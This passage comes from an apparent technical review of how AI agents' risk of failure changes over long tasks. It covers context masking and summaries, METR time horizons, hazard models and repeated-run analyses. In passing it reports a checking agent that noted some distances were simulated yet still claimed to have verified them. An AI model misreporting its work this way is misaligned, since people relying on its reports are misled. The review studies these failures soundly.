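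With masking, the version of Gemini that did not think before acting averaged 44 steps instead of 50. It solved 35.6% of tasks instead of 32.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Summaries lengthened its runs to an average of 52 steps. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. That would explain both their results and those of Xia and colleagues, because an agent that doesn't see its failures keeps going, which sometimes leads to success in a search but only spends more money in a hopeless repair.

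Whether to stop is itself a decision, so making better decisions and making more attempts are partly the same thing. The evidence that clutter affects the decision to stop is stronger than the evidence that it makes each search or edit worse. When stopping too soon counts as failure, the effect on stopping is enough to make the hazard of failure rise.

### When removal backfires

Zhang and colleagues masked all tool outputs except those from the last five steps in search agents, and found that the benefit depended on the model and its search tool. The largest gain was 11.7 percentage points, for Qwen3.5-35B with a strong search tool on BrowseComp-Plus. With the same tool, GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.1 points while making an average of 69 more tool calls per question, and Tongyi-DeepResearch lost 1.1 points. Masking corrected about three of Qwen3.5-35B's answers for every one it made wrong, but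 the ratio for GPT-OSS-120B was about one to one. When masking made an answer wrong, the agent typically had to search again for evidence it had already found.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong models can already filter out noise, so masking removes evidence they could use. This is plausible, but a model that scores 80% also has less room to improve than one that scores 60%. The pattern also has exceptions. With masking, GPT-OSS-120B lost 4.8 points on GAIA, where it had scored 72.8% without it, but gained 8 points on xbench-DeepSearch, where it had scored 70.0%.

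In the same study, the models gave about 26% of their attention to tool outputs and about 54% to their own reasoning, even though the tool outputs were much longer. The latest output received about 10%, the one before it 1.7%, and older ones about 0.7% each. Agents also seldom reopened pages from the middle of a run. This explains why masking old outputs usually does little harm. Why it would help is less clear, since the models pay so little attention to those outputs. But many small shares of attention can add up, and masking also shortens the context, which may help for the reasons in the section on length.

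Error messages seem to be worth keeping. Zhang and colleagues exempted them from masking. When they masked the error messages too, a 4-billion-parameter model's share of failed attempts to open a page rose from 18.6% to 22.6%. This is compatible with Gumaan's findings on copying, in which exact repeats fell to zero when a description of the failure replaced the failed call. An agent may need to know what went wrong without seeing the failed call again.

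The right amount of history to keep also depends on the harness. With OpenHands, another coding agent, masking with a ten-step window made results much worse, and it matched summaries only after Lindenbauer and colleagues extended the window to 58 steps. They think this is because OpenHands keeps failed retries in the history, whereas SWE-agent deletes some of them, so ten steps of OpenHands' history contain less useful information. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking had the most serious loss, solving 40.4% of repairs with its full history, 36.4% with masking and 31.4% with summaries.

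### The sawtooth

If the build-up of text raises the hazard, regular summaries should make the hazard drop after each summary and then climb until the next, rather than rise steadily throughout the run. In the earlier example, where the hazard starts at about 1% and grows by 0.1 percentage points per step, a summary after every 25 steps that returned the agent to its starting condition would bring the hazard back to about 1% each time.

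| Step | Hazard without summaries | Hazard with summaries | Runs still clean without summaries | Runs still clean with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 56% | 56% |
| 26 | 3.6% | 1.1% | 54% | 55% |
| 50 | 6.0% | 3.5% | 16% | 31% |
| 100 | 11.0% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 10% |

The sawtooth pattern would be hard to see in data from many runs. Harnesses usually summarize the history when it reaches a certain number of tokens, which happens at different steps in different runs. Averaging those runs would smooth the pattern into a nearly flat hazard of about 2.3%, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that a growing context does no harm.

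The example also assumes that summaries are perfect. If each of the three summaries had a 10% chance of introducing a fatal error, about 7% of runs would survive 100 steps, still far more than 0.2%. But if the hazard were constant at 1% per step, summaries would have no rise to undo, and the same three would lower survival from 37% to 27%. Whether regular summaries help depends on how steeply the hazard rises between them and how likely each one is to introduce a fatal error.

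Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured that loss in *CompAct-Bench*. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three of its trial runs, stopped a successful run of each partway through, and had one of twelve models summarize the history in about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary and could take no more steps than the original run had needed from that point. It completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summarizer, Claude Opus 5. The step limit exaggerates the loss, because some continuations would have needed extra steps even with the full history.

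When the summary came three quarters of the way through a run instead of one quarter, the success rate fell from 52.9% to 34.6% in search tasks but rose from 64.0% to 86.1% in coding tasks. A coding agent's progress is partly in the files it has changed, so it can recover some of what the summary omits. With the changed files but no history or summary, the agent still completed 71.9% of the coding tasks from the latest stopping point. A search agent's findings are mostly in its context, so more of them can be lost when the summary comes late in the run.

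Failed agents were 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work when a summary left out something critical. Other summaries presented a tentative finding as settled, which was more common in runs that ended too early than in runs that used up their steps. This second error may be harder to correct, because the summary has also removed the evidence against the finding.

It also matters when the history is summarized. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which the agent had to verify four facts to identify the "Medusa mushroom". Summaries at fixed intervals erased facts it had already verified, and it guessed "Morel Mushroom". In mathematics problems with repeated summaries, a small model's answer changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times. Some of those changes might have happened without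 the summaries, since models don't always give the same answer twice.

Li and colleagues then let the model decide when to summarize, with written instructions to do so when part of the task was complete and to wait if a line of reasoning was unfinished. On three sets of search questions, GLM-4.7-Flash scored an average of 36.6% without summaries, 41.5% with summaries at a fixed threshold, and 46.4% when it chose the moment using these instructions. When it chose the moment without the instructions, it scored 41.0%, no better than with the fixed threshold.

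## The view that the hazard is constant or falls

Even if an agent's history never impaired its performance, the agent would fail more often on long tasks than on short ones, because a long task gives it more chances to go wrong. On the fifth view, late failures come mainly from this accumulated chance and from early faults that surface late. The simplest version of this view treats the hazard as constant, while a newer version has it falling as a run continues without failure. Much of the evidence comes from comparing success rates on tasks of different lengths.

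### Measuring tasks by human time

An agent's step count is a poor measure of a task's length, partly because failing runs often drag on. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, instead uses the time a human expert needs. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing financial trades, with a goal of making it 30 times as fast. Skilled professionals tried most of the tasks, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as each task's length.

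Each agent attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve for the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human $t$ minutes:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The chance of success is 50% at $t = h$, so $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls around $h$. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months.

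A horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary widely among tasks near the horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

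The human times are also rough. METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The times leave out failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that accounting for them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

### A half-life for each agent

Ord asked why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a 16-hour one, if the longer task is just two eight-hour tasks in a row. Ord's answer was that the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The time horizon is then a half-life, and the chance of success is

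$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

If an agent has a constant hazard of roughly 1.2% per human-minute, it has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 25% chance at two hours and about 6% at four. For an 80% chance of success, the task can be no longer than about 19 minutes, and for 99%, 52 seconds.

The hazard would be constant if a long task were a chain of parts that all had to succeed, with the risk in each part proportional to its length. The chance of success would then be the same whether someone described an hour's work as one task or as six ten-minute ones. Ord also inferred that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, because otherwise they could fail one part and still complete the whole task.

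Ord's one-parameter curve fitted the results for six agents roughly as well as METR's two-parameter curve, although Ord did not test this formally. It also explains why 50% and 80% horizons have grown at the same pace, with doubling times of 207 and 204 days in Kwa and colleagues' data. If the hazard halves every seven months, every horizon doubles in that time. The model can explain why agents fail on long tasks without assuming that attention fades, agents copy their mistakes or the history becomes cluttered.

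Some of the figures already fitted poorly, however. A constant hazard makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was only a quarter to a sixth as long. Humans differed even more from the prediction. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would leave a success rate of 0.4% at 12 hours, yet they were still above 20%. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, but that halves the success rate each time the length doubles, instead of every 1.5 hours.)

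### The Weibull curve and Ord's change of mind

The Weibull curve lets the hazard rise or fall:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}, \qquad h(t) = \frac{k}{\lambda}\left(\frac{t}{\lambda}\right)^{k-1}.$$

Here $h(t)$ is the hazard at time $t$, $\lambda$ sets the time scale, and $k$ is the shape parameter. If $k = 1$, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. If $k$ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a machine part that wears out, and if $k$ is below 1, it falls. At $k = 0.6$, the hazard drops by 24% every time $t$ doubles.

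In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. According to Zhao's summary, $k$ was about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. The table shows what these values imply for agents or people with a 50% chance of success on a one-hour task.

| Length of task in human time | Constant hazard ($k = 1$) | $k = 0.6$ | $k = 0.37$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 86% |
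| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Agents are more likely to succeed at very long tasks if the hazard falls than if it is constant, but less likely to succeed at very short ones. With $k = 0.6$, an agent that has completed the first hour of a two-hour task has a 70% chance of finishing it, compared with 50% if the hazard is constant. But it is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about three seconds, compared with 52 seconds if the hazard is constant.

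On 4 February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew the claim that the hazard is constant and concluded that agents' hazards systematically decline. The refit persuaded Ord because $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have meant little, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Values of $k$ between 0.63 and 0.82 would also produce the gap that Kwa and colleagues had found, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. This is not independent confirmation, because the data overlap.

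Newer models had a larger $\lambda$, which lowers the hazard at every point, but the shape parameter $k$ stayed near 0.6 by Ord's reading. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like $k$, since its 50% horizon was very long and its 80% horizon only average. But its estimated $k$ was close to those of other models. This puzzled Ord, who suspected noise.

Outside the middle of the range, it is hard to tell from the data which curve is right. In METR's tests, the Weibull curve predicted results on held-out families of related tasks about as well as METR's usual curve, but its 99% horizon was a twentieth as long. Newer models add little evidence at the long end, because METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities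 were also getting harder to measure.

The choice of unit can change the conclusion too. Hamilton's $k$ describes risk per minute of human time, but an agent may not need twice as many steps for a task that takes a human twice as long. If it needs only about 50% more, a $k$ of 0.6 in human time corresponds to a constant hazard per step. Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that it hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily.

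Success falls more slowly than it would under a constant hazard. This is the best statistical argument for this view, because we might expect success to fall faster than that if growing context or accumulating mistakes made agents much less reliable during a run. However, Zhao argues that we cannot infer the hazard within a run from such success curves.

### Why a run might become safer

Early decisions can determine whether the rest of a run succeeds. Zhao and colleagues found that false premises about the task or the computer were the most common cause of decisive errors in failed coding runs, accounting for 30.7%. In one run, an agent tried to create a shared folder with `sudo`, a command for acting as administrator. The system reported that it had no such command, but the agent concluded, without evidence, that it lacked permission and ended up creating the folder in the wrong place.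 An agent that creates the right folder no longer faces that risk later in the run.

Runs that survive the early steps could have a lower risk of failure later for two reasons. The agent may become more reliable, for example because it has learned how the software works and now has a test that catches mistakes. Or the runs that started badly may mostly fail early, so that most of the runs left are ones that started well. Suppose that in 40% of runs the agent has misunderstood the task and has a 5% chance of failing at each step, while in the other 60% it has understood the task and the chance is 0.5%. Across all surviving runs, the hazard falls from 2.3% at the first step to 0.8% at step 51, even though the risk in each run stays the same.

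The agent's own work gets safer only in the first case. In the second, a late step is exactly as risky as an early one within the same run, and the hazard falls because the runs still going are the less risky ones. Someone supervising many agents would see the same decline in both cases, and in both would have good reason to check each agent's understanding of the task early.

### Early faults, late symptoms

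Records of failed runs support the other part of the view, that trouble late in a run often starts much earlier. Zhao and colleagues' coding runs, described in the first section, showed this delay. Wang and colleagues also found it in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, which they had a language model annotate. In the 88 runs that came from one of their two collections, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run.

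Agents often had evidence of an error but rarely acted on it. In 72% of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 32 runs the evidence was already there when the error first occurred. In 41 runs no agent mentioned the evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that some distances were simulated but still reported that it had verified the gyms. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually made a new plan that kept the false belief, so they repeated the same loop in a different form.

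This weakens the case for late deterioration, because an agent that makes a mistake near the start and never rechecks its work will fail late without becoming more error-prone. But a long or cluttered context could also be why the agent fails to use the evidence. That explanation is least convincing for the 32 runs in which the evidence was available as soon as the fault occurred, since most faults occurred early, when the context was still fairly short.

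But the 67% figure exaggerates the delay. Wang and colleagues dated the symptom to the step where the agents gave their failing output as final or where the run ended, which places most symptoms near the end by definition. Many of the runs were also short. Of the 88 runs, 59 came from a system whose runs had a median of nine steps, so 18% of the way through is about the second step. The other 29 runs had a median of 33 steps, but in 55% of them a content filter stopped the agents and the harness then produced the final answer.

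### How reliable are the dates?

The date given to a fault also depends on how a fault is defined. Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, which favours early dates. People had separately labelled the decisive mistake in the same 88 runs, and the model's date was earlier than theirs in 37 and later in 11.

Other tasks show a different pattern. For *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three people annotate each of 486 failed runs in customer service and software repair. The critical errors often came in the middle or later part of the run. Qi and colleagues think this is because agents first gather information, by questioning a customer or exploring a code repository, and only then make the decisions that matter. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* found that first errors in failed research runs were concentrated at the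 start and the end. The timing of errors may therefore depend mostly on when a task requires difficult decisions. If so, a cluster of errors early or late in a run is weak evidence of how the error rate changes across steps of equal difficulty.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such labels point to the right step. They took 47 failed runs by a coding agent and restarted the agent many times from different points in each run to see how often it could still succeed. If a step caused the failure, the success rate should be lower after it than before. Four language models had labelled the first mistake in each run. For 66% of their labels, the success rate did not drop at the labelled step. Human labels were not clearly better, since the rate did not drop at 5 of the 10 that the researchers could test.

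The models also disagreed about when the first mistake occurred. GPT-6.1 Sol placed it at a median of 23% of the way through a run and o3 at 47%, although both had read the same runs, so the point where errors appear to begin can depend on the choice of annotator. The human annotators in Zhao and colleagues' study agreed closely with each other, but their agreement doesn't show that the step they labelled caused the failure.

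### What failed runs can say about the hazard

The hazard at a step is the share of runs that make an error there, out of all the runs that reach it without one. A sample of failed runs leaves out the successful ones, so it overestimates the hazard, especially at later steps. This is true even if we know exactly when each error occurred.

Suppose every run has 100 steps and fails if it contains an error. The table compares three hazards that all start at 3% per step.

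| Hazard over the run | Median step of the first error in failed runs | Of all runs clean after step 50, share that fail later |
|---|---|---|
| Falls evenly from 3% to 1.5% | 21 | 61% |
| Stays at 3% | 22 | 78% |
| Rises evenly from 3% to 6% | 21 | 93% |

The median is almost the same in all three cases, so finding that half of all faults enter in the first fifth of a run doesn't show that the hazard falls. Early errors are common even when the hazard doubles, because most runs have already gone wrong before they reach the riskier steps. The three cases differ in the last column, but calculating it requires data from the successful runs.

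Expressing a fault's position as a share of the run adds another distortion, because the longer an agent keeps working after a mistake, the earlier the mistake appears. In 24% of the failed coding runs, the agent mainly tried to fix the wrong problem after the point of no return, for a median of 21 more steps.

Data from failed runs can still limit the share of faults that late deterioration could have caused. If half the faults that caused a set of failures occurred in the first 18% of the run, a mechanism that affects only later steps can't have introduced those faults, though it may have stopped the agents from recovering. To find out whether the risk of error rose over the remaining steps, researchers would also have to record when the first errors occurred in successful runs.

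## Can success rates on longer tasks show how the hazard changes?

A curve of success against task length includes successful runs, which records of failures leave out. But each point on the curve comes from different tasks, so the curve's shape depends on how the tasks differ as well as on what happens within a run. Hamilton (2026) fitted curves whose hazard falls with length. Ord concluded from those fits that the hazard falls during a task, but that doesn't follow if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

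### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Suppose an agent works on equal numbers of easy and hard tasks that look alike. Its hazard is 1% at every step of an easy task and 10% at every step of a hard one, so the average hazard at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, 82% of the runs on easy tasks are still free of errors, compared with 12% of those on hard tasks. Most of the error-free runs are therefore on easy tasks, and the average hazard among them has fallen to about 2.2%, even though the hazard within each run has not changed.

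The average can fall even while every run becomes riskier. In the last row of the table, the hazard on each task rises by the same amount at each step and has doubled by step 21.

| | Step 1 | Step 11 | Step 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hazard if each task's hazard is constant | 5.5% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Average hazard if each task's hazard doubles by step 21 | 5.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% |

In the second case, the average hazard starts to rise only near step 30, when hardly any runs on hard tasks are left. A researcher who had only shorter tasks would report a falling hazard even though the agent's hazard was doubling.

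Statisticians know this effect from studies of human lifespans. Death rates climb almost exponentially through adult life, but most studies find that the climb slows at the oldest ages. The explanation in *Using a penalized likelihood to detect mortality deceleration* is that only the most robust people live that long. *Information measures and design issues in the study of mortality deceleration* gives the standard model, in which each person has a fixed number $z$, called frailty, that multiplies a baseline hazard shared by everyone:

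$$h(t \mid z) = z\,h_0(t).$$

People with high frailty tend to die first, so the average frailty of the survivors keeps falling. For agents, frailty is a property of the task, and the differences between tasks of equal length are usually called heterogeneity.

In a footnote to the 2025 paper on half-lives, Ord raised the possibility that some tasks are riskier per minute than others, in which case a constant hazard on each task would look like a falling hazard across all of them. The 2026 post reporting a falling hazard does not address this. Ord also noted that METR's human results combine people of different ability, which would also make the human success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer. This may partly explain why Hamilton's fit gave humans a lower $k$ than any leading model.

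METR's tasks differ a great deal in difficulty even at the same length. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if a model's success depended only on task length, its repeated runs on a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) gives each task its own difficulty and estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% chance of success on a 21-minute task of typical difficulty. For a task picked at random, it had the same chance only if the task was less than one minute long. A statistician who works with METR replied that part of this variation in difficulty probably comes from errors in task lengths that people had estimated instead of timing.

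How long a task takes people predicts its difficulty for agents even less well when the tasks are different kinds of work. METR (2026) found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for its mostly software-based tasks.

### One curve, three hazards

Zhao worked out how much a success curve leaves open. In Zhao's model, an agent's chance of completing a task that takes a human $t$ minutes is

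$$p = e^{-Z\,(t/s)^k}.$$

Here $Z$ is the difficulty of the task, $s$ sets the time scale, and $k$ is the shape parameter from the previous section. It now applies to each task separately, so $k > 1$ means that the hazard rises within a task. The total risk, $Z(t/s)^k$, is the hazard added up over the whole task. Difficulty can vary between tasks in any way, as long as the mix is the same at every length. The success curve is the average of $p$ over all tasks of a given length.

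Zhao proved that the model can exactly reproduce METR's usual curve, which has slope $\beta$, if and only if $k$ is at least $\beta$. If the slope is 0.8, a falling hazard ($k = 0.8$), a constant one ($k = 1$) and one that rises linearly ($k = 2$) can all produce the same curve, each with a different spread of difficulty. Adding more tasks wouldn't distinguish them if the agent attempts each task only once.

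Hard tasks always drop out first, so variation in difficulty can make a rising hazard look constant or falling, but it can't make a falling hazard look like a rising one. A fitted Weibull shape parameter $k$ of 0.6 therefore shows only that the true $k$ is at least 0.6. Zhao also simulated an agent with a constant hazard on tasks of mixed difficulty. A Weibull curve fitted to the results had a shape of 0.53, lower than the value of about 0.6 that Ord took as a sign of a falling hazard.

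The time horizons give a quick check on the slope, which is 1 or less when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found ratios between a sixth and a quarter, so their curves are compatible with a constant hazard on every task. If the slope is above 1, only a rising hazard fits.

The slope also depends heavily on a few failures on very easy tasks. In a test, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The curve became steeper without the easy failures, so the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record. Its 80% horizon almost doubled. On a survival curve, the same failures would appear as a high hazard in the first few minutes, whatever caused them.

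### What a second run adds

Repeated runs of the same task provide information that the success curve lacks. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its runs on one-hour tasks. It may have a 50% chance on every such task, or it may always solve half of them and never solve the others. The success curve is the same in both cases, but two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time in the first case and 50% of the time in the second.

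Within Zhao's model, the chance that both runs succeed depends on $k$. On a task with difficulty $Z$, that chance is

$$p^2 = e^{-2Z\,(t/s)^k},$$

so two runs carry twice the total risk of one. A single run would carry the same risk on a longer task. If the hazard is constant, the task has to be twice as long. If the hazard rises, the second hour of a task is riskier than the first, so the total risk has doubled before the length has. In general the length must be multiplied by $2^{1/k}$, and averaging over all tasks gives

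$$S_2(t) = S\!\left(2^{1/k}\,t\right),$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance that one run succeeds and $S_2(t)$ is the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed. The table applies this at the 50% horizon to a curve with a slope of 0.8.

| Hazard within each task | One run is equally risky at | Both runs succeed | Second run succeeds if the first did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling ($k = 0.8$) | 2.4 times the length | 33% | 67% |
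| Constant ($k = 1$) | 2 times the length | 37% | 73% |
| Rising ($k = 2$) | 1.4 times the length | 43% | 86% |

For a fixed curve of success against task length, runs of the same task agree more when $k$ is larger. If all tasks were alike, a steeply rising hazard would make success fall sharply with length. Tasks must therefore differ more to produce the same gentle curve, so the agent nearly always succeeds on some and nearly always fails on others.

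METR's figures for GPT-5 allow a rough check. Near its horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks and had mixed results on another third. If it succeeded half the time on each task with mixed results, two runs on the same task would both succeed about 42% of the time, which is close to the table's last row. But the check assumes that the slope is 0.8 and that a handful of runs is enough to show which tasks GPT-5 always solves.

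Inferring whether the hazard rises or falls doesn't require the Weibull formula. Zhao proved that if the average hazard from the start of a task never increases as the task gets longer, a single run must be at least twice as long as each of two equal runs to match their combined risk of failure. If it matches that risk at a shorter length, that is evidence against both a constant and a falling hazard, but it doesn't show that the hazard rises at every point.

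### METR's runs compared in pairs

METR has published the results of individual runs in two releases, the first with 170 tasks and the second with 228. Zhao estimated $k$ for each model that had repeated runs on enough tasks. Zhao defined frontier models as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. There were five in the first release and ten in the second.

No model showed a clearly falling hazard. Zhao selected the data in many different ways, and no model's 95% interval for $k$ lay entirely below 1 in any of the analyses. Some hazards may still fall, since many of the intervals included values below 1. But for most of the frontier models, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard. The table shows how many of the frontier models with enough data had an interval entirely above 1.

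| Runs that Zhao compared | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs on the same task | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, human-timed tasks only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| All pairs, tasks with estimated times only | – | 0 of 6 |

The second row matters because runs that METR launched together may share a fault, such as a server problem. They would then succeed or fail together for reasons unrelated to the task, which would look like a rising hazard. Zhao therefore sorted the runs into batches by start time and compared only pairs of runs from different batches. In the second release, five of the ten frontier models had too few of these pairs for an estimate. The estimates for o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex still pointed to a rising hazard, while the intervals for Claude 4 Opus and Claude Opus 4.6 included a constant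 hazard.

A separate analysis of the same data supports the same conclusion on average. Zhao reports that Merlet Echavarría (2026) calculated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in four runs out of four. This length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. In Zhao's model, a constant hazard would make it four times shorter, and the observed ratio corresponds to a $k$ of about 1.6.

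Some of the estimates are surprisingly high. For GPT-5 in the first release, pairs from different batches gave a $k$ of about 3.3, with an interval from 1.9 to 8.1. Taken literally, 3.3 means that the hazard becomes about five times as high every time the agent gets twice as far into a task, which is much steeper than the straight-line rise that Guo and colleagues fitted to their puzzles. A longer context or a more cluttered history seems unlikely to account for all of that increase, although the lower end of the interval would mean a nearly straight-line rise.

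The most serious weakness is in the third row. When Zhao used only tasks that people had actually completed under timed conditions, no frontier model in the second release clearly pointed to a rising hazard. Fewer tasks make for wider intervals, but the estimates moved too. Across all the models with enough data, the median $k$ was about 1.5 with all tasks, 1.3 with human-timed tasks and 1.0 with estimated times. (The last figure covers 13 models, and the other two cover 20.)

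The full set shows a stronger rise than either of its parts, so combining them may create some of the effect. The two kinds of task are not spread evenly across lengths. METR (2026) had human timings for only 5 of the second release's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so most task lengths at the long end of the curve are estimates. Zhao gives this changing mix and errors in the human times as possible explanations but could not confirm either.

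The result was more robust in the first release, where data from three of five frontier models still suggested a rising hazard on human-timed tasks. But the two releases share 155 tasks, so the first doesn't provide fully separate evidence. Zhao also didn't combine the two strictest conditions, human-timed tasks and different batches, for the first release.

### What the estimates assume

Comparing runs from different batches removes only the effects of faults specific to one batch. A fault that affects every batch, such as a scoring program that always rejects a valid solution, would still make the runs' results agree.

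The choice of runs can also distort the result. METR reports that it often has to restart runs because its software breaks or a task needs fixing. If METR reran tasks that were both long and hard more often than others, the tasks with enough runs for the analysis would no longer have the same mix of difficulty at every length. Zhao worked out two examples in which this sort of selection made a constant hazard look like a falling one.

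Zhao's estimates also rely on METR's formula for the success curve. In METR's own comparison, several other curves predicted new results about as well. When Zhao used a more flexible curve, every model's interval included a constant hazard, and the intervals were too wide to be informative.

Errors in the human times may have the opposite effect. METR estimates that 80% of its guesses at task length are within a factor of four of the true value. If the recorded times scatter randomly around the true ones, the errors flatten the success curve and make $k$ look smaller than it is. Correcting for this raised the median $k$ of frontier models from about 2.6 to 2.9 in the first release and from 1.9 to 2.3 in the second. But if the true times scatter around the recorded ones, as they might when an expert gives a whole group of tasks the same round figure, the correction is too large.

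### Is a long task a short one continued?

Even a perfect estimate of $k$ would describe the hazard within a run only if the start of a long task were as risky as a shorter task of the same difficulty. For example, an agent's first hour on a two-hour task would have to be as risky as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. METR's data can't be used to test it because they don't include the same task at two lengths.

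The assumption is doubtful for METR's tasks, because the short ones differ from the opening minutes of the long ones. One short task is to pick out a shell script from four files, while one long task is to speed up a trading program. METR also deliberately leaves out the tasks that would fit the assumption best, such as a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row, which it defines as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that can be understood only by knowing the earlier ones.

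Without the prefix assumption, a $k$ above 1 means only that the total risk of failure grows faster than human time. Longer tasks might simply be harder from the first minute. Suppose an agent succeeds on 61% of one-hour tasks and 22% of two-hour tasks, so that the total risk is 0.5 for the first group and 1.5 for the second. Two accounts fit these figures equally well:

| | Risk in the first hour of a two-hour task | Risk in the second hour | Runs intact after one hour | Runs intact after two hours |
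|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent becomes less reliable | 0.5 | 1.0 | 61% | 22% |
| The task is harder throughout | 0.75 | 0.75 | 47% | 22% |

The total risk triples when the length doubles, which gives a $k$ of about 1.6 in both cases. Repeated runs of the two tasks can't show which account is right, because METR scores only the final result and the two accounts' predictions differ only at the halfway point.

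Even with a better measure of length, agents may fail longer tasks more often because those tasks need harder actions. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks in six families and measured each task's length by the number of actions in a reference solution, which avoids counting the extra steps that a failing agent takes. Tasks with longer reference solutions had lower success rates, but the researchers caution that this doesn't prove that length causes failure.

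The rival reading explains why $k$ can be as high as 3.3 even if reliability doesn't fall rapidly during a run. It also fits Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes, then rises for longer tasks. But METR's data don't rule out a real rise in the hazard within runs. Zhao concludes that the data are consistent with both readings and that further statistical work on them can't show which is right.

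### Cutting one task at several lengths

Zhao proposes cutting the same task at several points and running an agent many times on each version. Each shorter version must be the beginning of the longer ones. A programming project with tests after each stage would suit this design, because the same kind of test could score every version.

In the example above, researchers would run the first half of the two-hour task as a separate task. If the agent completed it 47% of the time, a constant hazard would predict a success rate of 0.47 × 0.47, or 22%, on the full task. If the agent completed it 61% of the time, the prediction would be 37%, so an actual rate of 22% would show that the second half was riskier than the first. With 100 runs of each version, the gap between 22% and 37% would be only about twice its standard error. A convincing result would therefore take several hundred runs or many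 such tasks, whereas METR currently launches six runs per task.

Cutting the task removes differences between tasks, but the second half of a project may still be harder than the first. To keep difficulty equal, researchers would need stages they can reorder, so that each comes early in some runs and late in others. Runs of the same task also differ, since some begin with a misunderstanding and fail early. These early failures would make the measured hazard fall as runs go on, so any rise the experiment found would probably be an underestimate.

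Finally, Zhao proposes planting a mistake at a chosen step in some runs and comparing what follows with clean runs at the same point. If later errors became more common after the planted mistake, even when the scoring allowed for its direct consequences, that would be evidence of self-conditioning. The share of runs with planted mistakes that got back on course would measure recovery. If the hazard also rose in the clean runs, which contain no earlier mistakes, that rise would need another cause, such as the length of the context or the clutter in it.

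## Do step-by-step experiments show a rising hazard, and is length or step count the cause?

METR scores only the end of a run. When a task consists of many small, similar steps, researchers can score every step and compare late steps with early ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, did this for 400-step runs. In some of those runs, Serval also changed one of the model's past answers, much as Zhao proposes.

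### A ledger with 400 easy steps

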